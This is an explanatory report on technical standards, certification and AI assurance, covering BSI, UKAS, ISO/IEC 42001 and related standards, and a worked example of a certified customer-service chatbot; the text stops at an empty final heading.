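# Standards and assurance markets alongside regulation for AI safety

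## What are technical standards, certification and assurance?

A technical standard is a published document in which an expert committee sets requirements, methods or guidance for doing something the same way each time. Standards cover paper sizes, house wiring and, increasingly, parts of how companies build and manage artificial intelligence (AI). Laboratories, auditors and certifiers charge fees to check whether a product or a company meets a standard, and the part of this business that deals with AI is called AI assurance. Governments that want AI to be safe can pass laws and set up regulators, and many also rely on standards and private checkers for part of the work. Supporters think this makes regulation more precise and faster. Critics worry that certificates companies pay for will replace rules.

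### What makes a document a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from a joint guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). HZN's *Standard*, an entry by Croatia's national standards body, gives the definition in full. It describes a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, with the aim of achieving the best possible order in a given context. The definition does not mention safety, so how well a standard protects safety depends on the requirements its committee sets. A note to the definition adds that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, which is harder to achieve for AI than for electrical wiring.

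Consensus also has a technical meaning. *Formal AI Standardization* (Jones and Tan, 2023), a presentation for the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, quotes the official definition as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. This doesn't require unanimity, so a committee can publish a document despite a minority's objections, but an important group that keeps objecting can hold it up.

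Some standards contain requirements and others only guidance. The American National Standards Institute's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) shows why this matters for certification. ISO 9001, on quality management, contains requirements, so an auditor can check whether a company meets each one. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, contains only guidance, so an auditor has nothing to check a company against, and any certificate would be invalid.

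A standard binds nobody by itself. Legislatures pass laws, which bind everyone within their scope and carry penalties. Regulators issue guidance to explain how they interpret the laws they enforce, and they can usually change it without anyone else's consent. A company's policy binds only that company, and only for as long as its managers choose to keep it. Jones and Tan rank the non-legal documents, with professional codes and corporate specifications at the bottom, documents from private consortia above them, and national, regional and international standards at the top. An AI developer's own safety policy belongs near the bottom however strict it is, because no one outside the company had to agree to it.

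Voluntary standards can still have legal effect. BSI's *What you need to know about standards and the law* gives the example of a Trading Standards officer, a local official who enforces UK consumer law, checking a toy. The law may require only that the toy be "safe", so the officer turns to EN 71, the European toy safety standard, and a toy that fails it will probably count as unsafe in law. A contract can also make a standard binding between two firms. In some fields, anyone who follows a listed standard gains a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers, though evidence can rebut the presumption, as the UK government's *Standardisation* guidance points out.

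### Four kinds of standard

Terminology standards specify what words and symbols mean. ISO 4217, for example, sets the three-letter currency codes on exchange-rate boards, such as GBP and JPY. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI concepts. Sinclair and Koene describe it in *What's the point of AI standards?* as part of a common language that other standards can build on.

A test-method standard specifies how to measure a property, but not what result is good enough. ISO 24444, for example, gives one procedure for measuring a sunscreen's sun protection factor, in which a laboratory compares how much ultraviolet light it takes to redden volunteers' skin with and without the sunscreen. A rough AI counterpart is ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers how to assess how well machine-learning systems sort things into classes.

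Product standards do set the threshold. EN 71 is one: a toy passes or it fails.

A management system standard sets requirements for an organisation's processes rather than its products. A bakery certified to ISO 9001, for example, has procedures for setting quality aims and for finding and correcting faults, but its bread may still be poor. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI, so a certificate to it covers how a company manages AI, not how any particular model behaves.

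### The chain of checking

ISO/IEC 17000, the official vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" (in the edition from Slovenia's standards body, SIST, 2020). The assessor selects what to look at, examines it, reviews the findings, reaches a decision and issues a statement. The examination may be a test, which determines some characteristic by a set procedure; an inspection, which can rest on professional judgement where the requirements are general; or an audit, in which the assessor gathers information and compares it with requirements fixed beforehand.

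Four steps lead from the text of a standard to a certificate that other people have reason to believe.

1. An expert committee writes the standard and a standards body publishes it. The publisher need not check anyone. ISO issues no certificates and does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification.
2. A certifier assesses a company or product against the standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. Certification means this written statement by an independent body.
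3. An accreditation body assesses the certifier, to establish that it is competent and impartial. The UK government's *Accreditation* guidance calls this "checking the checkers". In the UK the job belongs to one not-for-profit organisation, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which lives mostly on fees from the bodies it accredits.
4. The government recognises the accreditation body. British ministers appointed UKAS under regulations of 2009, and the law requires them to monitor it and to have it undergo regular evaluation by its peers. They also depend on its work: under the UK government's *MoU DBT and UKAS 2023* (2023), a memorandum between the business department and UKAS, accreditation is the basis for appointing the bodies that carry out legally required product checks.

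An information security certificate held by BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, a British professional body, shows how standards and certification fit together. The standard is ISO/IEC 27001, which began as the British standard BS 7799. BSI, the certifier, attests in its *Certificate of Registration* (2024) that BCS operates an information security management system that complies with the 2022 edition. BCS first registered in January 2016, and its current certificate runs from 13 January 2025 to 12 January 2028.

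Despite its broader heading, the certificate covers only the work of a BCS operations team that handles certifications, training providers and candidates' results. BSI adds in the small print that the certificate relates to the holder's management system "and not to the products or services", and that it gives no immunity from legal obligations.

UKAS accredits BSI Assurance UK Ltd, the company that issued the certificate, to certify management systems under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for such certifiers. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2024) sets out the scope of that accreditation in 32 pages, and a careful customer would check that the certificate falls within it. The government and a single world body sit above UKAS. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) announced that the world body had replaced two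 older organisations on 1 January 2026. Under its arrangement, national accreditation bodies evaluate one another and recognise the results of one another's work.

Mutual recognition allows a certificate issued in one country to be accepted in others. Amazon's cloud business, according to AWS's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, got its information-security certificate from EY CertifyPoint, which is accredited by the Dutch Accreditation Council. AWS expects the certificate to be recognized in every country with a body in the international accreditation system. It also warns customers that using its services does not make them certified. Presumably, a firm that builds a product on a certified developer's AI model would not become certified by doing so either.

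EY CertifyPoint (2024) notes on one such certificate that assessing by sample has inherent limits, and disclaims any assurance about how the certified company actually performs against the standard.

A company can also use a certifier that is not accredited. ISO tells buyers to look for accreditation but adds that it is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. The UK government, however, reports that British certifiers are concerned about the growing number of organisations offering certification without UKAS accreditation, and warns that falsely suggesting one has it may be an offence.

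### Who checks, and what they check

When a company assesses its own product, this is first-party conformity assessment, and the resulting statement is a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if a hired consultant does the work under the company's control. A customer who audits a supplier is a second party, because the customer has a user's interest in the outcome. The ISO/IEC 17000 vocabulary also classes regulators that protect consumers as second parties. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest, and only a third party's statement counts as certification.

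Independence in this vocabulary means freedom from another's control or authority. The definition does not mention payment, and the company being assessed commonly pays for the assessment. If an AI developer hires an outside laboratory to test a model and controls how the laboratory does it, the test may still be first-party work, regardless of how it is publicly described.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate covers a particular article, such as a model of smoke alarm, and a management system certificate covers an organisation. A body competent to certify one is not necessarily competent to certify the other, and UKAS treats them separately. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) accredits the same BSI company to certify products under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. A third kind of certificate covers an individual's knowledge or skills. These kinds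 are easily confused. BCS, for example, has a certified management system and also certifies people, but the information-security certificate it holds is not evidence of the quality of its examinations or the competence of anyone who passes them.

Process certification applies to how something is done. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), officials considered certifying the procedures that AI assurance firms use, such as their method of auditing for bias. They thought this could make services more consistent. But a certificate is static while good practice in AI is still changing, and they saw a risk that certification would imply a consensus that does not exist.

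### AI assurance

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. For AI, that is trustworthiness. Assurance is broader than certification. An internal team that tests a chatbot and reports to the board is doing assurance, even if nobody issues a certificate.

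A risk assessment looks for what could go wrong, from privacy breaches to malicious use. A bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair treatment. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), describes performance testing as measuring a system against quantitative requirements or benchmarks set in advance. Conformity assessment and certification mean the same as they do elsewhere. These forms of assurance overlap, and a conformity assessment often includes performance tests.

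The government's guide works through the standards that an auditor would draw on to check recruitment software for bias. The auditor needs to define bias, measure it, find out what procedures the developer has for dealing with it, and decide how much is acceptable. For the last step, the guide lists a specification on treating unwanted bias and a technical report on bias, which it also lists under definitions and measurement. Neither title suggests that the document sets a limit on acceptable bias. The auditor gets a good deal of help with measuring bias but apparently much less with deciding whether it is small enough.

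This gap matters because, according to the guide, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The argument is that a customer can trust an assessor's conclusion only if both know what the assessor measured against. In the 2025 roadmap, the UK government conceded that standards for AI systems and for their assurers were still developing, and that the quality of the services on sale was unclear. By the government's own definition, then, some of what firms sell as AI assurance is advice. The formal chain has begun to cover AI, at least for management systems. UKAS was assessing certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 during 2025, and ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported the first accreditation that November.

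### The case for using standards and law together

The usual argument for combining law with standards is that the law should set the goal and the penalty, and standards should supply the technical detail. A parliament can require AI systems to be safe and fair, give a regulator powers and set fines, but few of its members know how to measure the robustness of a neural network, and amending a statute is slow. Standards committees include people who build and test these systems, and they can revise a standard without a vote in parliament. However, they lack the power to enforce it, as Sinclair and Koene note of ISO. BSI's *Standards and regulation* describes much the same division, with standards carrying the technical detail so that legislation can concentrate on long-term aims such as product safety.

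Rhode (2024) points out in *The surprising role of voluntary standards in AI regulation* that companies in different countries can follow the same international standard, while each country's law stops at its border. For example, a user's query to a Mexican language model might go to a data centre in Arizona and on to a research team in France within seconds. Rhode also notes that British guidance for regulators on the government's AI principles already referred to 17 international standards.

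Some of this comes from interested parties. BSI, which sells standards, suggests in a brochure for government that voluntary standards "may provide better, faster and more flexible solutions" than regulation. Elsewhere, BSI explains that standards rarely cite the law because legislation could change within a standard's lifetime. Both statements can be true, since a committee might write a standard quickly and seldom revise it, but the second gives little reason to think that standards always change faster than legislation.

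The division of labour is still untested for AI safety, and it could fail in several ways. Standards committees may not yet know what makes an advanced AI system safe, in which case a law that defers to them has no real requirements. They may know but write standards too slowly, or write standards about management when the danger lies in the model. A certifier may check against a weak requirement, or check a strong one carelessly because the company being assessed pays for the assessment. And where the law attaches no consequence to failing or skipping the check, the developers who most need checking can decline it.

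## What does a national standards body such as BSI do for AI?

BSI runs the committees in which outside experts write British standards, publishes and sells those standards, and represents the UK in the international and European organisations where most AI standards originate. Other divisions of the group sell certification, testing and training. A company that wants to show it manages AI well can buy both the standard and the certificate from BSI.

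### A private body with a public job

BSI dates from 1901, has had a Royal Charter since 1929 and has no shareholders. Its purposes under the charter include preparing and selling standards. The charter also lets BSI sell certification, testing and training, as long as this does not harm its standards work.

BSI is the UK's national standards body under an agreement with ministers. In the UK Government and BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), the government recognises BSI as the sole producer of British Standards and as the UK member of ISO, IEC and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. The agreement is not legally binding, and either side can end it with a year's notice. BSI (2024) acknowledged that its status has no statutory backing.

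BSI is not a regulator. If an AI developer ignores British Standards, BSI itself cannot inspect the company against its will, fine it or order its product off the market. The government can ask BSI for a standard and negotiate its timing and content, and officials on a BSI committee indicate how acceptable a draft would be for regulation or public purchasing. But ministers have promised to respect BSI's independence, and a formal British Standard still needs the committee's consensus.

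BSI gets most of its money from customers. The group's revenue was £748.9 million, according to its *Annual Report & Accounts 2025*. The division that develops and sells standards earned £85.6 million of that, or about 11%, and the two divisions that certify, audit, test and train earned about 80%. The government grant is much smaller. It was £2.48 million in 2020–21, according to BSI's *BEIS Annual Report 2020-21*, and £500,000 of it went towards membership of ISO and IEC.

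The case for a grant is that standards are partly a public good. A firm that helps write a standard bears the cost, but its competitors can use it too. The 12,643 people on BSI's committees are volunteers, so the employers who give them time for this work probably contribute more than the Treasury does.

### From proposal to review

Most AI standards in the British catalogue begin at the international level. ISO/IEC 42007, a draft framework for designing schemes to assess AI systems, is a useful example of the process because it was still being developed in late 2026.

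A new standard starts as a proposal, and the countries on the international committee vote on whether to take it on. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists the framework among the committee's new areas of work. A working group then writes the text. For the framework, ISO's AI committee shares this group with CASCO, the ISO committee on conformity assessment. National bodies comment on early versions, called committee drafts.

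Once the text is reasonably stable, it becomes a draft international standard and people outside the committees can comment. *International Standards on AI*, a page from OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology, gave 3 November 2026 as the deadline for comments on 42007. Comments had to go through national standards bodies, so a British hospital or charity would send its objections to BSI. In 2025, BSI published about 2,300 drafts for public comment, across all subjects.

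Each national body also has one vote on the draft. Under ISO and IEC rules, the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The working group goes through the comments and decides what to change. If it changes the technical content, the members vote again on a final draft. BSI then publishes the British edition. At least every five years, ISO asks its members whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard.

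BSI takes a purely British standard through similar stages: proposal, drafting, public comment, comment resolution, approval and publication. In June 2026, its AI committee's page, *ART/1*, listed 110 projects in progress, 45 published documents and 12 withdrawn ones.

A national standards body can withdraw its edition of a standard without abandoning the standard itself. BSI withdrew its 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, in March 2026, but was still promoting the standard that July. The most likely explanation is that European committees had adopted the same text and BSI replaced its edition with one carrying the European prefix.

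The dates in the catalogue also give some idea of the pace of the work. In 2023 Jones and Tan listed a report on visualising data quality as due in February 2024, but BSI published it in May 2026. Another, on synthetic data, was due in November 2024 and was still being drafted in June 2026.

### The British committee and the two it mirrors

ART/1 is a mirror committee, which means it follows the work of an international or European committee, agrees a British position on each draft, and nominates experts to the groups that write the drafts. It can also develop its own British standards.

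It had 118 members in 2023. Jones and Tan report that 24% came from universities and research institutes, 18% from large companies, 14% from small and medium-sized firms, 8% from consultancies, 6% from government and 4% from non-profits. Another 16% were individual experts. The academic share is higher than one might expect, though a membership list does not show who attends or who drafts.

ART/1 influences standards through BSI, which casts the UK's vote and submits comments on the committee's behalf, and through the experts it nominates to international working groups. Under ISO and IEC rules, these experts act in a personal capacity rather than as delegates, so an engineer from a British AI company can argue for a clause that the UK later votes against.

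The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides its secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. By September 2025 it had 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, with 40 published documents and 61 active projects. The UK has one of the 49 votes. Liaison organisations can follow and contribute to the work but cannot vote. They include the European Commission, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

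SC 42 writes general standards and sets up joint groups with other committees for particular fields, including functional safety, software testing, health and finance. In its plans, one working group put data management for AI agents on its 12-month list, while another put a "potential AGI related topic" at five years or more. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and anyone who expects it before 2030 will find that timeline late.

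The European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has a narrower and more urgent job. It adopts international standards that fit European needs and writes new ones where they don't, especially the harmonised standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. JTC 21 and SC 42 share people as well as texts. James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit, who spoke at the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026*, co-leads JTC 21's risk management standard and edits an SC 42 document on benchmarking and red-teaming (deliberately attacking) large language models. People whose main concern is AI safety therefore do sometimes lead the drafting.

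### European membership after Brexit

BSI remained a member of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC after Brexit because neither is an EU institution. Each has 34 national members, according to DSIT's *Shaping tomorrow*, the UK's digital standards strategy for 2026 to 2030. British experts still write European AI standards and sometimes lead the work. One example is BS EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the standard and credited British experts among those who led its development.

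Membership also requires BSI to adopt European standards as British Standards. BS EN 18286 is therefore a British Standard meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, which is not UK law. It should still be useful to British firms that sell in the EU.

BSI can influence European standards but does not make the legal decisions about them. Under the memorandum, it takes part in European standards policy "to the extent possible" and within the rules of CEN and CENELEC, including the EU's standardisation regulation, 1025/2012. Since a 2022 amendment to that regulation, only national bodies notified by EU member states can make the main decisions on standards requested by the European Commission, such as whether to adopt them. It appears that British experts can still help draft the standards behind the AI Act, but that BSI has no deciding vote on them. The Commission also chooses which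 standards to request and which to cite in the Official Journal. In its announcement, BSI describes EN 18286 as providing a presumption of conformity, but a standard does this only once the Commission cites it, and the UK has no say in that decision.

### Faster documents and home-grown ones

BSI offers a publicly available specification, or PAS, for those who cannot wait for full consensus. A sponsor, such as a government department, trade body or company, pays BSI to develop a document on a chosen subject. BSI assembles a smaller group of experts, consults more widely on the draft, and can usually publish in months. It also offers BSI Flex, a format for documents it expects to revise frequently.

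A PAS is not a British Standard, and BSI has promised the government that it will keep the two from being confused. It has also promised to let other interested parties take part when participants fund the work, and to try to convert a PAS into a full standard where the market will accept it. The speed of a PAS would be valuable in AI, where a new kind of product can spread within a year. The drawback is that the sponsor, which may be a company with a product to sell, picks the subject.

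BS 30440, a full British Standard published in 2023, sets out how to validate AI products for healthcare. The validation includes a product's clinical benefit, its performance, how safely it fits into clinical work and whether it treats patients fairly. Its requirements apply to the product itself, so a hospital can ask a supplier to show that a product meets them.

The UK can also turn its own policy into a European standard without going through ART/1. The government drew up a code of practice on the cyber security of AI, and officials then took it to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards organisation. DSIT describes the resulting standard, EN 304 223, as a baseline for securing AI systems throughout their life.

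### The AI Standards Hub

Committees like these are hard for outsiders to follow and even harder to join. In January 2022, the UK Government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence* announced a pilot to help with this. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, led the pilot with support from BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the UK's measurement standards.

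The AI Standards Hub set out to track standards, train people to use and shape them, bring interested groups together, and research gaps in them. It does not write standards itself. It promised particular attention to civil society and small firms, which rarely have staff to spare for committee work. Its most concrete product is the *Standards Database*, a searchable catalogue of more than 500 published and draft standards from many organisations.

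There is little evidence of the AI Standards Hub's effect. In Oxford Information Labs' *AI Standards Hub Pilot Evaluation Report* (2023), nearly 70% of survey respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage with standards. That is encouraging, but people who answer a survey about the Hub are likely to view it favourably, and their agreement does not show that the Hub changed any standard.

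The AI Standards Hub held its second global summit in Glasgow in March 2026, and UKAS joined the partnership that month. Since then the Turing Institute has begun to step back to concentrate on AI for national resilience, leaving NPL and BSI in the lead. BSI, which sells standards, is therefore jointly in charge of a programme meant to examine them. In August 2026 the Hub's website carried a notice that it would reopen soon, though under the government's strategy the Hub is still expected to help more people take part in standards work.

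### BSI as certifier and tester

BSI's commercial side sells three main kinds of AI check. One is certification of AI management systems, for which BSI issued several certificates in 2025. It also offers an informal "pre-certification" review that identifies gaps before the formal audit.

The second service tests algorithms and datasets. BSI's *EU AI Act Readiness Assessment and Algorithmic Auditing* describes how BSI uses tools from Citadel AI, a Japanese company, to calculate measures defined in technical standards. The tests cover bias, fairness and robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs change). The software can automatically generate a report, which BSI's assessors use in their review. BSI concedes that not all the relevant standards would be ready during the AI Act's transition period, so the assessment would change, and clients who passed in different years may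 have passed different tests. By the end of 2025 BSI had completed its first AI performance assessments and issued its first mark of trust for AI performance.

In its third role, BSI acts as a notified body, doing its EU work through a Dutch subsidiary. Manufacturers cannot sell many medical devices in the EU until a notified body has approved them. *Building trust in AI* (BSI, 2025) reports more than 50 reviews of AI systems under the EU's medical device laws, from MRI technology to dental software. This is the role in which BSI comes closest to being a regulator, since its refusal can keep a product off the market. Its authority here comes from EU law, not from its position as the British standards body. During 2025, BSI was also preparing to seek designation under the AI Act.

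These services are still small. BSI reported strong growth in AI work in 2025, but "from a relatively small base".

### The conflict of interest and the ring fence

The objection to this arrangement is that BSI helps to decide what standards exist, but earns far more from checking companies against standards than from publishing them. It therefore has a reason to favour standards that create work for certifiers, and it might give its own certifiers an advantage over their competitors. For example, Jones and Tan list the UK as a leader on ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that certify AI management systems, and BSI is one of those firms. BSI also advises officials, at an early stage of policy, on how standards and assurance could put their plans into practice. This advice may be good, but BSI has a commercial interest in it because it sells both standards and assurance.

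BSI's reply is partly that the commercial work pays for the public work. The profits let it maintain standards that would not cover their own costs. The other part is a set of separation rules, which the memorandum calls "the ring fence":

- BSI must spend the government's money only on its work as national standards body, and account for it separately.
- Managers must not run the standards side to favour the commercial side, to the detriment of the standards work or its users.
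- If the two sides collaborate, BSI must offer similar opportunities to outside businesses as far as competition law requires.
- British Standards must not discriminate between certifiers.

BSI's standards work is not fully separate from its commercial business, whose profits normally cover any losses on standards. The memorandum gives no one enforceable rights, so a rival certifier with a grievance would have to rely on competition law or complain to UKAS.

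BSI would struggle to shape the text of an international AI standard to suit its auditors, because outside experts write the text, other certifiers can take part, and dozens of countries vote. Bias in the choice of subject is more plausible. Three of the world's most-used management system standards, on quality, the environment and information security, began as British Standards, and BSI certified 20,517 clients to the quality standard alone in 2025. An organisation with that history will tend to see a new problem such as AI as something to manage, document and audit. The ring fence does not address this tendency, which need not involve bad faith.

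### Germany, France and the United States

Germany and France have organisations much like BSI. DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, is a private association that the federal government recognised by contract in 1975. It is less involved in certification than BSI and leaves most of it to DIN CERTCO, a company in the TÜV Rheinland testing group. France's AFNOR is also an association, but a government decree defines its public role. Like BSI, its group includes a certification business. DIN and AFNOR are the national standards bodies of EU countries, so they can vote on the AI Act's harmonised standards, whereas BSI apparently cannot.

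ANSI represents the United States in ISO but, unlike BSI, does not write its country's standards. Many professional societies and industry groups write them, and ANSI accredits and coordinates these private organisations. The United States therefore has no single national publisher of standards.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US federal agency in the Department of Commerce, funded mainly by Congress, and its core work is the science of measurement. Unlike BSI, it does not hold its country's seat in ISO or sell certificates. NIST can publish guidance on AI under its own name after consulting the public, without needing a committee of outside interests to agree. It also supports private standards work. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) describes one such programme, which NIST runs by agreement with the standards developer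 ASTM International, with ANSI as a partner.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is even less like BSI. Its staff test advanced AI models, particularly for capabilities that threaten national security, and work with developers on how to measure them. Its closest British counterpart is the government's AI Security Institute, while NIST as a whole is more like NPL.

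## What do the existing AI standards require, and how far do they reach safety?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international AI standard that companies can be certified against. It requires a company to manage its AI systematically, with someone in charge, a method for finding risks, and records. It does not set a level of performance that an AI product must reach. Most related standards give guidance on one part of this management work.

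### Inside ISO/IEC 42001

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. It shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, so a firm already certified to both can reuse a good deal of its paperwork.

A company first identifies its role, since a firm that trains a model faces different risks from one that buys a chatbot. It then decides whether its management system will cover the whole company or only part of it. All later steps apply only within that scope.

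Top management must adopt an AI policy, provide resources and make someone responsible for conformity. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the system, but it doesn't have to include specific commitments, such as withholding a model that fails a safety test.

The risk assessment matters most for safety. The company writes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies risks, assesses their potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates how likely they are, and compares the results with its criteria. The process must be designed to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. Managers then approve a plan for treating the risks and accept the remaining risk. A company willing to accept large risks can therefore conform as easily as a cautious one, provided it stays within the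 law.

A separate impact assessment covers what a system could do to people outside the company. It must include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings. The standard defines a control as any measure that maintains or changes a risk, and notes that controls may not always have the intended effect. A NIST crosswalk, which maps the agency's AI risk framework onto the standard's final draft, shows that the controls cover subjects such as data provenance, event logs, suppliers, communication of incidents, and "verification and validation", which includes testing. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh point out that the controls place requirements on the process but leave many details undefined. The company chooses its own tests and pass marks.

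The company compares the controls it needs with this list and writes a statement of applicability, recording which controls it has adopted or excluded and why. It can leave out controls that it judges unnecessary in its risk assessment, and add others. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore have quite different safeguards, and a customer who wants to know which ones a company has should ask for the statement.

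The remaining clauses require the company to maintain the system by monitoring its performance, carrying out internal audits and reporting the results to top management. When the company finds that it has broken a requirement, it must correct the fault and deal with the cause.

A good argument for regulating management in this way is that a test result can be out of date within weeks, as developers update models and customers find new uses for them, whereas a company with a working process can notice the change and respond. But the company has to look for the right problems, and the standard mostly lets it decide what those are.

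### What an auditor samples and what the certificate says

India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, reproduces the audit rules in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents to understand its management system and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check that the company does what its documents describe by interviewing staff, watching them work and reading records. They return at least once a year, and a full recertification audit follows in the third year.

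Auditors look at samples, so an auditor might read a few dozen of a company's thousands of records of staff overruling an AI system. The rules NABCB sets out require the audit report to carry a disclaimer about this sampling. The client can also declare source code or raw data too sensitive to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without them, and if it can't, the audit does not go ahead.

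Gierl (2026), who works for the American certifier Schellman, describes in *ISO 42001* the evidence that auditors ask for. For human oversight, they want logs, records of cases passed to a person, and proof that staff have been trained to overrule the AI, as well as a written policy. Auditors often find that companies buying AI have supplier contracts without audit rights or deadlines for reporting incidents, and that developers cannot produce a documented bias analysis or trace where their training data came from. This is the impression of one practitioner whose firm sells audits, but it suggests that an audit can reveal real gaps.

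The certifier must confirm that serious faults have been corrected before it issues a certificate, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones. The people who did the audit cannot make the certification decision.

The certificate identifies the company, the activities covered, the standard, the dates and the version of the statement of applicability. It must also make clear that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services as certified. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the certificate does not certify that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

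A customer could easily think certification means that someone has tested the software. Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page from a vendor of customer-service software, describes certification as demonstrating the use of controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". That is close to the language of the standard, but a hurried buyer could misread it this way.

### What the neighbouring standards add

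**ISO/IEC 42006** sets rules for the certifiers. Until July 2025 they had only the general rules for auditing management systems. Under the new standard, an auditor needs at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. A certifier may not advise a client on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits. It must have insurance or equivalent cover. ISO/IEC (2025) also includes a binding annex on calculating audit time, which should make it harder for certifiers to compete by offering shorter audits.

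The experience requirements are modest. One year of AI work is probably enough to check that a company keeps logs, but not to judge whether a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are any good. The audit team must together cover the relevant technical field and can bring in experts. Its leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, though three information-security audits are enough for up to two years after 2025.

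**ISO/IEC 42005**, published in May 2025, is a guide to assessing how an individual AI system affects people and society. It gives detail on the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires but describes only briefly. **ISO/IEC 23894** gives similar guidance on risk management. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that both are guidance, so nobody can be certified to them. A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 while using other methods.

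**ISO/IEC TR 24027** is a 2021 technical report on bias that describes ways to measure it, such as comparing a system's error rates for different groups of people. It sets no limit on how large the difference may be. ISO/IEC 42006 lists the report among the documents an audit team should know.

ETSI EN 304 223, the European baseline for AI cybersecurity that grew out of the British code of practice, deals more directly with the AI system itself. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to the end of its life, and they address attacks specific to AI. These include data poisoning, where an attacker plants bad examples in the training data, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Developers must test models for security before releasing them. But the baseline covers only security, and a model can give a customer dangerous advice without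 having been attacked.

### A certified customer-service agent

Suppose an energy supplier puts an AI agent on its chat line. The agent runs on a model bought from an outside developer, and it can look up accounts, arrange payment plans and book engineers. The supplier applies for ISO/IEC 42001 certification with the agent in scope, and passes. By then, the auditors have checked, at least by sampling, that:

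- the directors adopted an AI policy and put a named manager in charge;
- the company assessed the risk of wrong answers against its own criteria, and managers accepted the risk that remained;
- it considered how the agent could affect customers, including elderly and ill ones;
- it justified its choice of controls in a statement of applicability;
- its contract requires the model's developer to report incidents;
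- staff can take over a chat, and the logs show them doing so;
- internal auditors found some faults, and the company corrected them.

Then a customer writes that the flame on her boiler has turned yellow and that she has had a headache all day. These are signs of carbon monoxide, which can kill her. The agent apologises for the inconvenience and books an engineer for the following Thursday.

Nothing on the list rules this out. Before launch, the company might have tested the agent on 500 questions, nearly all about bills, and been satisfied with a score of 96%. ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify which questions to ask or what score is good enough, and the auditors did not question the agent themselves.

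A good auditor might notice that emergencies were missing from the risk assessment, and this is the audit's best chance of preventing the accident. But suppose the company did list emergencies and added a control requiring the agent to pass them to a person. The auditor would ask for records of the chats that the agent passed on. These would look fine, but they would not include the boiler chat, because the agent never recognised it as an emergency.

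Another weakness is that the model can change between audits. The developer may update it in March, two months after the audit, and the auditors may not return until the following January. The certifier requires clients to report major changes to the management system without delay, but a company might not consider a new version of its supplier's model to be such a change.

The standard becomes more useful after the accident, when it protects later customers by requiring the company to investigate, correct the fault and remove its cause. The auditors will check that the company did this.

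In practice, companies also choose their own measures. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain firm, applied ISO/IEC 42001 to an assistant built on a large language model. The firm mapped the standard's requirements onto its existing management systems, especially for information security, and drew up its own metrics for monitoring the assistant. The firm presents these metrics as a starting point for further measures of performance and safety. This is a sensible start, but another firm could choose weaker metrics and still conform to the standard.

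*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a method that takes an auditor's finding on one requirement of ISO/IEC 42001, along with the evidence for it, and adds a separate diagnosis of how well the system itself is protected. The diagnosis doesn't change a finding of "conforms", but it lets the reader see what that finding leaves open. The paper applies the method retrospectively to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. Weak points are easier to find when one already knows where the accident happened, so systems that haven't failed yet would be a harder test.

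### Checking the system: a facial emotion recogniser

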